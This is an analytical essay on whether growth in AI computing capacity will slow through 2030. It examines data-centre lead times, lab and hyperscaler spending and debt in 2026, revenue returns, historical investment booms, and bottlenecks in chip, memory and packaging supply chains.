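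From the first row of the table to the last, investment rises about ten-thousandfold, or four factors of ten, and lead time rises by four to five years. This gives Epoch's rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. A straight line fitted to the whole table also gives about a year per tenfold increase, but leaving out the new fab lowers this to about nine months.

Epoch's argument that long lead times slow growth depends on investors proceeding in stages. Otherwise, companies could order today everything they wanted for 2030, and even the slowest projects would arrive roughly on time. The second phase of Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would put about $10 trillion at risk for a very uncertain return. Epoch expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products earn, and only then decide on the next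 one. Longer projects delay each of these decisions and so slow growth.

Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which it said had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch moves that date to around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5x a year.

The one-year rule accounts for only part of that delay. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Adding one year makes it 3.9, which is equivalent to 1.8x a year and puts the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2032. Epoch gets to 2035 by letting the delays accumulate as compute grows. The result therefore depends on how strictly investors wait for one stage to pay off before starting the next.

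Epoch acknowledged that its estimate was uncertain, because companies can apply for permits before they have funding, Colossus was built much faster than usual, and better tests of AI models might reveal their economic value before anyone deploys them. Epoch also thought it plausible that each tenfold increase would add four months "instead of 8 months", although its stated rule was a year. At four months, growth would fall only from 2.2x to about 2.0x, a change that would be very hard to detect in a year or two of data.

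### What the laboratories spent in 2026

OpenAI's spending in 2026 shows no such slowdown. Epoch based its growth rate of 2.2x a year on OpenAI's annual compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Media reports put the total for 2025 at $16 billion. Growth of 1.5x to 1.8x, as the lead-time argument implied, would have raised that to $24–29 billion in 2026, and growth at the old rate of 2.2x would have raised it to $35 billion. OpenAI instead committed to about $50 billion.

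Anthropic's spending has grown faster still. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports a year-on-year rise of 300% for the second quarter, a growth factor of 4. The third quarter alone cost more than the whole first half (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic was catching up from a lower base, but at nearly $40 billion a year its spending was large enough to face the longer lead times in Epoch's table.

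The two companies could grow this fast partly because they were still taking a larger share of the world's compute. A laboratory can rent a finished data centre instead of waiting for a new one, so lead times did not limit their growth. The forecast was still wrong, because it was explicitly about the total compute of a single laboratory.

Construction has also been faster than expected. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, while the 2025 table listed two to three years for a very large site.

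The assumption about staged investment has held up worst. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it ordered much of its 2026 compute when its revenue was a small fraction of today's. Its commitments have since grown much larger. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts its noncancelable cloud agreements at roughly $450 billion over seven to ten years. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year. OpenAI has also raised its plans. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors the $856 billion figure five months after the $600 billion one.

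Some of Anthropic's lenders expect to pay for its Google chips in about 16 instalments over a little more than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Each instalment depends on the arrival of equipment that the lenders can seize after a default. The lead-time argument requires lenders to wait until they see whether the previous batch of chips made money, and these lenders are not doing that.

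The argument about fabs has not yet been properly tested, because growth through 2026 relied on existing fabs and on wafers that phones would otherwise have used. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years from March 2026, because it must build more cleanroom space before it can install more machines. If lead times slow the growth of AI compute, they will probably do so at the fabs, and they will slow the whole industry rather than one company. A laboratory could then grow faster than the others only by outbidding them.

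### When spending stops growing

Funding may set a limit even if factories can keep up. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates when this would happen. He follows the largest training systems, meaning the chips, buildings and networks that a company can use together to train one model:

| Year | System | Calculations per second (16-bit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
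| 2022 | GPT-4's: about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.2 × 10^18 | not given |
| 2024 | Those of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5: about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's Abilene site: 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Continuation of the trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | Continuation of the trend | not given | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, computing speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Cost rises 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026, and price-performance improves about 1.4x a year. Small changes in the cost trend make a large difference to the cost by 2030. If cost rose sixfold every two years instead of about 5.5-fold, the systems would cost $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030.

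Nesov considers a $140 billion system barely plausible for one company, and he thinks a $770 billion system "probably can't actually happen" unless AI has become far more capable by then. He compares AI with today's technology giants, which earn on the order of $100 billion a year from products that are mildly useful to everyone. A company with revenue on that scale can't buy a $770 billion system every two years. If AI could do a substantial part of human work, the better comparison would be the global job market, which is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the limit on spending would be much higher.

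Once spending on each system stops rising, compute grows only as price-performance improves, and its growth rate falls from 3.55x a year to 1.4x. Compute grows about 2,000-fold in six years at the faster rate, but the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 22 years at the slower one, until 2050.

Readers of the post questioned that drop, and the most useful reply analyzed growth in terms of chips instead of spending. The commenter suggested that in the near term, the compute of a training run grows about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's figure, because chips get faster (1.35x a year), factories make more AI chips (1.65x) and the largest run uses a larger share of them (1.5x). After the boom, the share stops rising, production growth slows to perhaps 1.3x and chip improvement to 1.2x, which leaves about 1.56x a year.

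Nesov reached almost the same number when he let spending grow instead of holding it flat. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in today's money, while a big technology company could spend about $80 billion a year by 2025, three to four times as much. If AI companies grow at a similar pace after 2028, spending rises about 1.1x a year. Combined with a 1.4x annual improvement in price-performance, compute grows about 1.55x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase arrives around 2045 instead of 2050.

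The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both start from guesses about growth over two decades, and small changes to those guesses would change either result. In this scenario, Nesov thought a funding limit would cause a crash in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level, rather than steady growth of 1.55x. He did not particularly expect the scenario itself, since it assumes no transformative advance in AI before 2045.

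Another commenter pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could fall, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that margins were at most about 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would save less than three of the 22 years. A different reader expected the slowdown to be worse, because chip companies pay for research out of sales, so price-performance might stall if sales stalled. Nesov agreed this was possible but noted that the price-performance trend had survived earlier technical setbacks.

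Growth in the world's total compute would fall by much less than the drop from 3.55x to 1.55x, because part of the 3.55x comes from the largest systems taking a larger share of all chips. Without that factor, the commenter's near-term figures give 1.35 × 1.65, or about 2.2x a year, the same as the estimate from hyperscaler capex and price-performance. If the funding argument is right, growth in new world capacity will therefore drop from between 2.2x and 2.5x a year to about 1.55x, still slightly faster than solar power grew in its best decade.

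### Who has paid so far

Lenders have been more willing than a strict version of the funding argument implies. Anthropic announced a $50 billion buildout in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the buildout. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. The total debt is about twice what Nesov estimated for Abilene, but it covers several sites rather than a single training system. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

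However, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt, so most of the lenders did not rely on Anthropic alone. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of that portion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. Broadcom and its financial partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of AI systems through 2028. If the price per gigawatt and the guaranteed portion stayed the same, that would mean close to $700 billion of debt and $600 billion of guarantees. Broadcom may not be able to guarantee twenty times as much debt as it did in this deal.

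According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing about 70% a year, while their cash flow from operations has grown about 23%. Epoch AI, which did the underlying analysis, projected that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, almost half of capex would have to come from outside investors or reserves two years later. If capex grew only as fast as cash flow, the compute they buy each year would grow 1.6x a year (1.23 × 1.3) with price-performance improving at its long-run rate, or about 1.8x at its recent rate.

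This is stronger evidence for a slowdown than Nesov's extrapolation, because it rests on company accounts and does not require a guess about 2030. It does not show when growth will slow, because the five companies can spend more than they take in for as long as investors expect the chips to pay off. All five were profitable, most held large reserves, and Alphabet had recently raised $85 billion by selling shares.

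Investors and buyers showed a few signs of growing caution late in 2026. OpenAI was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian report that draws on Reuters. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company's cash burn roughly 80% above forecast. The same outlet reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's chips, after prices had risen earlier in the year. Rents could be falling because supply has caught up with demand, or only because buyers are waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips. OpenAI was still planning to grow, and expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while tripling its revenue to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI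 expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

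## The case that high returns pay for faster growth

People who expect fast growth to continue reject the assumption behind the argument that funding will run out, which is that AI revenue will eventually stop justifying larger purchases of compute. They argue that most past industries slowed because each expansion earned less than the one before. Mobile phone makers ran out of first-time buyers, and electrolyser makers never had enough customers. If each new round of investment in AI keeps earning as much as the last, AI has no such reason to slow.

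Company accounts offer a partial test of whether high returns can pay for faster growth. If AI revenue grows at least as fast as spending on compute, the average dollar of compute earns at least as much as before and investors have a reason to pay for more, whereas slower revenue growth means that returns are falling.

The argument is that customers pay more for AI, and AI companies spend much of that revenue on compute. Their bidding keeps chip prices and profit margins high. Hyperscalers then raise capital spending, and chip suppliers use the orders and profits to expand their factories.

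### From customers to chip suppliers

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. It rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Growth usually slows as companies get larger, but here it sped up, from 3.1x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and an annualized 7.5x in 2026. The total mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price that customers pay for its models on cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

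Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed during 2026. Its revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and about $17 billion in the third, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The second-quarter increase was equivalent to growth of about 37x a year, and the third-quarter increase to about 4.6x. By the third quarter, revenue was therefore growing only slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending, which was rising 4x a year. OpenAI's growth may have sped up in the meantime. A Reuters source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) said OpenAI had told investors that its run rate had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year.

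You and Bye give two explanations for the surge. The first is that coding agents, which write and test software on their own, may have become good enough to sell widely in late 2025. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before slowing to 3x the next year. The second is that every large improvement in AI may attract its own wave of customers. The argument from high returns depends on the second explanation, and one surge in coding isn't enough evidence for it.

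AI providers spend more on compute as their revenue grows because heavier use takes more compute to serve. An expert in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that ordinary software costs almost nothing to provide to one more user, but someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. In April 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic could not keep up with demand and that paying customers faced outages and usage limits.

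Anthropic's accounts are also the best evidence that returns have held up. Its compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Revenue rose by $30.7 billion, or about $2.10 for each extra dollar of those costs, which fell from about 170% of revenue to about 57%. The comparison is imperfect because earlier spending partly paid for the models that earned money in 2026, and some of the 2026 spending went to models that will earn money later.

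Chip rental prices are a second sign of strong demand. Because price-performance improves by 30% to 49% a year, the rent on an existing chip should fall by roughly a quarter to a third each year. Instead, rents rose 30% in early 2026, which points to a shortage. The shortage may not have lasted, since rents were reportedly falling later in the year. Epoch AI mentions the rise only in passing and gives no price series.

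AI companies measure usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the demand for tokens with the number the world's chips could produce. Epoch assumed that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusted its calculations to match 111 test runs of a closely related model. The chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each request contained.

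Epoch found that this capacity was growing 3.4x a year. Meanwhile, the number of tokens Google processed grew about 10x, and one estimate of the total for all providers shows similar growth. A later Epoch estimate puts the growth of capacity for AI agents at 4.6x, which is closer to the growth in tokens but still slower.

Epoch's figures leave the timing of a shortage very uncertain. Epoch estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, based partly on how heavily software engineers at Meta and Apple use AI. If demand is at the top of that range and requests are very long, the shortage has already begun. If demand is at the bottom and requests are short, it would not catch up with supply until about 2030.

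Token counts are also weaker evidence of returns than revenue, because tokens have become cheaper. At its launch, GPT-4o cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4. OpenAI has since cut the prices of its cheaper models again and told investors that usage rose as a result, according to The Paypers. A company with a severe shortage of computing capacity would be unlikely to cut prices unless its models had become much cheaper to run.

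This demand reaches chipmakers such as Nvidia, whose revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of sales left after direct production costs, was 74.8%, so its products sold for about four times what they cost to make. In an industry with falling returns, prices and margins usually come under pressure as output grows, but Nvidia doubled its sales while its margin rose slightly, from 73.4% a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025). The company expects its margin to fall to 71% to 72% next quarter, which Business Today's *Nvidia Q3 earnings* attributes to the cost of increasing production of its new Rubin systems.

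Hyperscalers have responded by spending more than they planned. Analysts' average forecast for the five largest companies' 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Those companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter, more than double what they spent a year earlier, according to CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). Their spending had previously been growing 1.7x a year.

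Nvidia passes some of this money on to its suppliers. Its commitments to buy parts and production capacity rose from $119 billion in its first fiscal quarter to $390 billion in its third. Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Nvidia expects to take delivery of $203 billion of these purchases in its next fiscal year, which is about 1.7 times its annualized production costs in the latest quarter, and Nvidia can still order more.

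| What is growing | Growth factor per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | about 10x | Year to spring 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | 4.7x, then 7.5x | 2025, then January to August 2026 | You and Bye |
| Compute spending of OpenAI and Anthropic | 3x and 4x | To 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | 2.1x | Year to October 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
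| Capex of five hyperscalers | over 2x | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | CryptoPotato |
| Nvidia's direct production costs | 1.9x | Year to October 2026 | Calculated from NVIDIA and Tom's Hardware |

Revenue grows more slowly at each step of the supply chain from AI companies to hardware factories. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they were taking a larger share of its chips. Their revenue shows that customers value AI, but it is growing much faster than orders for new hardware.

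### How much investment could be worthwhile

Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model built to estimate how AI might change the economy, gives an extreme version of the argument from returns. In the model, spending on compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people now do. This raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more compute. Under these assumptions, people would be best off over time if the world invested $25 trillion in AI now, a result that Epoch AI itself calls dubious.

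The $25 trillion is about 25 times what the world currently spends on AI in a year, and nearly a quarter of annual world output. The figure is so large because AI that could do most human work would earn enough to repay it quickly.

The main reason to distrust the figure is that investors in the basic model know in advance how much work a given amount of compute will automate, and real investors don't. Suppose $25 trillion of AI investment has a one-in-five chance of returning $100 trillion, and otherwise returns $5 trillion. Investing everything at once then loses $1 trillion on average (0.2 × 75 − 0.8 × 20). But suppose investors can spend $2.5 trillion first, learn whether AI will pay off, and get back $0.5 trillion if it won't. They then invest the rest only if AI will pay off, and gain $13.4 trillion on average (0.2 × 75 − 0.8 × 2).

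The best reply to this invented example is that it ignores the cost of waiting. If AI can do most work, every year of delay costs trillions of dollars in lost output. But Epoch AI points out that GATE does not explicitly model many of the delays in building data centres and chip factories. Even if investors offered $25 trillion today, nobody could turn it into working chips this year. Investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief in early 2024 when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion.

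GATE shows that AI investment could be far too low if AI will soon automate most work. It does not show that this will happen, and investors' doubts about it keep spending below the model's figure.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued from history instead. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he predicted that AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. He cited earlier booms to show that this was possible. Private investment in British railways between 1841 and 1850 totaled about 40% of a year's GDP, and telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001.

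He forecast total spending of about $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. The 2026 figure was too low. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, and Nvidia's data-centre sales alone were running at about $430 billion a year by October. His revenue forecast was too high. He thought a single large technology company could reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026, but Microsoft had reported a run rate of just over $37 billion by July, and OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion only when added together.

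The railway comparison supports his forecast for 2027 better than the one for 2030. British railway investment averaged about 4% of GDP a year over the decade. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI computing was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. If it grew 1.7x a year, it would reach 4% in about two years. But the $8 trillion he forecasts for 2030 is roughly a quarter of today's US GDP, a far larger share than railways or telecoms reached.

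High investment also did not make Britain's railways grow several-fold a year. The network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to about 6,000 in 1850, or 1.2x a year. Aschenbrenner's examples show how much investors will spend on a new technology, but they don't show how fast that spending produces capacity.

### Whether revenue will repay the spending

Despite its revenue, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did. Without those changes, the loss was about $10 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so its revenue can cover its running costs in a good quarter.

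It is less clear whether the whole industry can earn back what it spends. You and Bye cite an estimate that generative AI revenue was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, while AI capex was approaching $1 trillion. Equipment earns money over several years, so revenue need not match capex in the year of purchase. If the equipment lasts five years, the length of Anthropic's lease on its Google chips, $1 trillion of it must earn an average of $200 billion a year after running costs to recover its purchase price, and more to cover any interest.

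The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose by $75 billion between January and August 2026, a pace of well over $100 billion a year. Repaying each new year of investment at the current level would take nearly twice that much additional revenue every year, and more once running costs are included. Some of it can come from other AI companies and from uses that the revenue estimate leaves out, such as better advertising at Meta. Buildings also last longer than five years, so their cost can be repaid over a longer period. The buildout can plausibly pay off, but only if revenue keeps growing very fast, and the required growth rises with investment.

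Hyperscalers' reported profits don't settle whether high returns can pay for faster growth, because companies deduct the cost of equipment gradually, as depreciation. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta deducted $44.5 billion, according to Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* (2026). Their capital spending was $165 billion, almost four times as much, so depreciation will keep rising for years even if that spending stops growing. But cloud revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon rose 38% to $126 billion that quarter, so customers were paying for part of the new capacity.

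Anthropic's ability to pay its future bills depends heavily on growth. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion falls due within a year and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). After the first year, the payments up to 2030 average very roughly $120 billion a year. If compute stayed at 57% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to make those payments, three times its third-quarter rate. It could reach that with much slower growth than it has had recently, but would struggle to if demand for coding agents stalled.

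Investors have so far been willing to take that risk. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 and a related private share sale raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). About $2 billion went to existing shareholders, and the rest would cover one and a half times the coming year's commitments. But the buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell computing capacity or chips to AI companies, so their investment is weaker evidence of expected returns than investment from buyers without such sales.

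### Spending beyond cash flow

Hyperscaler capex overtook operating cash flow, as Epoch AI had projected. In the third quarter of 2026, the five companies generated $199 billion in operating cash flow, about $32 billion less than their capex. A year earlier, operating cash flow had exceeded capex by $61 billion. These figures come from Binance Research, as reported by CryptoPotato, a cryptocurrency news site and a weak source for company accounts. But Alphabet's results are consistent with them. Its capex exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.07 billion, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports $9.07 billion negative free cash flow* (2026). Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the change a quarter earlier, which is within the range Epoch AI considered likely.

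Borrowing fills most of the gap. Companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds by mid-October, around 90% more than in all of 2025. Some are selling shares or leasing equipment instead. Meta aimed to raise up to $95 billion from shareholders, and SpaceX agreed to lease $40 billion of AI hardware through the investment firm Apollo, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Of the five hyperscalers, only Microsoft still funded all its capital spending from cash flow.

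If capex and cash flow kept growing at their earlier rates of 1.7x and 1.23x a year, the shortfall would reach about $360 billion a quarter in two years, or nearly $1.5 trillion a year, almost three times the pace at which companies issued AI-related bonds in 2026. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports a forecast of a much smaller shortfall, about $600 billion through 2028 for the four largest hyperscalers. But that forecast puts their total capex at $1.8 trillion, which would require spending to stay close to its 2026 level.

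Supporters reply that borrowing is normal when an investment pays off later, and that cash flow will grow faster once the new data centres are in use. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, to $30.7 billion, which partly supports this argument. But shareholders have become less patient. CryptoPotato reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its results and Meta's fell 7%, when both raised their spending plans.

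Smaller companies may already find money harder to get than chips. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. The article cites an estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The three companies have weaker finances than Microsoft or Google, so a shortage of capital would affect them first. Debt can probably pay for continued growth of 1.7x a year through 2027, but whether it can do so until 2030 is much less certain.

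### Railways and telecoms

Heavy investment shows that investors expect high returns, but in earlier infrastructure booms the returns disappointed. British railway investment peaked in 1847 at nearly 7% of GDP. By 1850, railway share prices and construction spending had both fallen by more than half. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than they could use, and the American operator WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002.

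Mistaken forecasts of demand played a large part. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has studied both booms, argues that investors ignored evidence available at the time. Telecoms companies often said that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year.

Customers already use most AI computing capacity, whereas telecoms companies built most of their cable for traffic that did not yet exist. In October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still could not meet demand after spending tens of billions of dollars. "I thought we were going to catch up," she told analysts, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge* (2025).

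This difference is real, but it applies only to chips already in service. Anthropic's commitments and Nvidia's orders for parts depend on demand in 2028 and later, which nobody can observe yet. Token growth of 10x a year could also become as misleading as the old traffic statistic, since it depends on falling prices and model size. AI chips are riskier than cable in that a chip left idle for three years loses much of its value to newer ones, while unused fibre can still be valuable after ten years.

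The main danger to compute growth is that a loss of confidence would quickly stop new projects. Epoch AI cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that AI-related investment provided nearly 40% of US economic growth in 2025, more than IT investment contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. A sharp fall in AI investment could therefore hurt the wider economy and make money even harder to raise.

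### What money can and cannot speed up

Wartime governments spent almost without limit, but in the most comparable cases their spending multiplied an industry's annual growth factor by only 1.4 to 2.2. Money from profits doesn't let a factory hire workers or install machines any faster than money from taxes does. High returns alone are therefore unlikely to speed up growth much more than wartime spending did.

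High returns could still make fast growth last longer. Military aircraft generated no income for their makers to reinvest, and orders fell once the government needed fewer of them. A profitable AI industry could fund its own expansion for many years. No past case has tested whether heavy industry can sustain wartime growth rates under those conditions.

AI companies can pay for priority over other customers right away. Anthropic may have paid well above the usual rate for xAI's Colossus data centres, and AI chipmakers can outbid phone makers for wafers. AI companies can also pay for overtime and extra crews. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's largest customers put their first Rubin systems into service in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Better designs may explain this as much as spending does.

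Building in parallel has saved more time. Anthropic's new data-centre capacity comes from five projects under several developers, each of which already had a site and access to power. One developer building the sites in turn would have taken far longer. The five projects will together provide about 1.4 gigawatts for computing equipment, according to Epoch AI. Lenders provided the money before construction began, partly because Google promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant stopped paying rent.

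Other steps take years at almost any price. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. New chip factories also need trained workers and usually waste many chips before their engineers perfect the process. Political pressure can shorten reviews, and companies can order machines early, but a larger budget does little to speed up a project already waiting for equipment.

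When supply can't keep up, extra spending raises prices instead of output:

growth of spending = growth of prices × growth of quantity

If spending on chips tripled in a year while suppliers could only double production, prices would rise by half. The 30% increase in chip rental prices suggests that spending outgrew production in early 2026. But Nvidia's margin barely changed over the year, so most of the growth in its sales paid for more and better hardware rather than higher markups.

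How much high returns can speed up growth therefore depends on the year. Orders placed in late 2026 can add data centres and memory by 2028. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years, so a decision to build one now would add little before 2031. How much new factories add by 2030 depends on decisions chipmakers made in 2025 and 2026, when AI revenue was much smaller and they had less reason to trust that it would last.

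## Whether a supply chain of a few firms speeds or limits growth

About half a dozen companies made most of those decisions. Designers such as Nvidia send their plans to TSMC, which makes the processors on leading-edge wafers. TSMC prints the circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has no competitor in the most advanced equipment. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC also does the advanced packaging, mostly by a method called CoWoS.

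A supply chain of a few firms might speed up growth, because they can agree on volumes and pay for them years ahead. It might also limit growth, because one cautious firm can hold back all the others.

### What each stage plans to produce

ASML's most important machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). It shipped 44 of the standard type in 2025 and plans about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Increases of 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028 would bring output to about 110 in 2028. ASML no longer expects these increases to meet demand in either year and is looking for ways to build more in 2028.

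Those are new machines, but chip output depends on all the machines in place. If chipmakers had between 200 and 300 at the end of 2025, a range chosen only for illustration, ASML's plan would multiply the total by 1.2 to 1.3 a year through 2028. Output could grow slightly faster than that because ASML's next model handles up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and the company sells upgrades for older machines.

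TSMC expects capacity for N2, its newest process, to more than double in 2027, according to the transcript of its October earnings call in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. But N2 supplied only 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% for the older N3. Doubling N2 revenue from that level would raise the two processes' combined revenue by about a fifth. TSMC also plans to start production at four more N3 factories between early 2027 and 2028, and it is converting older equipment to N3.

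HBM consists of stacked dies (single pieces of silicon) of DRAM, the working memory in phones, computers and servers. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects the industry's DRAM supply to grow by about 25% in 2027. HBM can grow faster by taking a larger share of that supply. If its share rose by half, HBM output would grow about 1.9-fold (1.25 × 1.5).

TSMC has promised to work with customers to provide enough CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

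| Stage | Main suppliers | Recent growth factor | Planned or expected growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines shipped | ASML | 1.5x in 2026 | 1.3x in 2027, possibly 1.3x in 2028 |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | 1.44x in 2026 (all TSMC sales, in dollars) | Over 2x in 2027 for N2 alone |
| DRAM, including HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 1.1x in one quarter (SK hynix, third quarter of 2026) | About 1.25x in 2027 |
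| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 2.6x in 2024, 1.9x in 2025 | Enough to meet demand, by TSMC's account |
| Finished AI chips | Nvidia and other designers | 2.1x in the year to October 2026 (Nvidia's data-centre sales) | Depends on the stages above |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked directly, but planned growth in machines and memory is far below the 2.5x a year at which new AI compute has been growing.

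### Output follows the slowest stage

Every AI chip needs a processor, memory and a package. The number of finished chips is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

chips = min(processors, memory ÷ memory per chip, packages)

Suppose there is enough packaging, processor and memory capacity to make 100 chips this year. Next year packaging capacity doubles, processor output grows 1.5x and memory output grows 1.4x. There is then enough packaging for 200 chips and enough processors for 150, but only enough memory for 140, so chip output grows 1.4x. Doubling packaging again would not raise output.

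Designers can get around the shortage by using less memory per chip. Some of SK hynix's customers, including Nvidia according to press reports, are moving from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones. SK hynix told analysts that these customers want to build more AI chips from a limited supply of memory. In the example, cutting memory per chip by a third would make the same supply enough for 210 chips. Processors would then be the slowest stage, so output would grow 1.5x.

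The real saving is probably less than a third. The 8-layer stacks may use next-generation dies, which each hold more memory. Samsung says those dies are larger, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, so fewer fit on each wafer. Less memory can also make each chip less useful for running AI agents.

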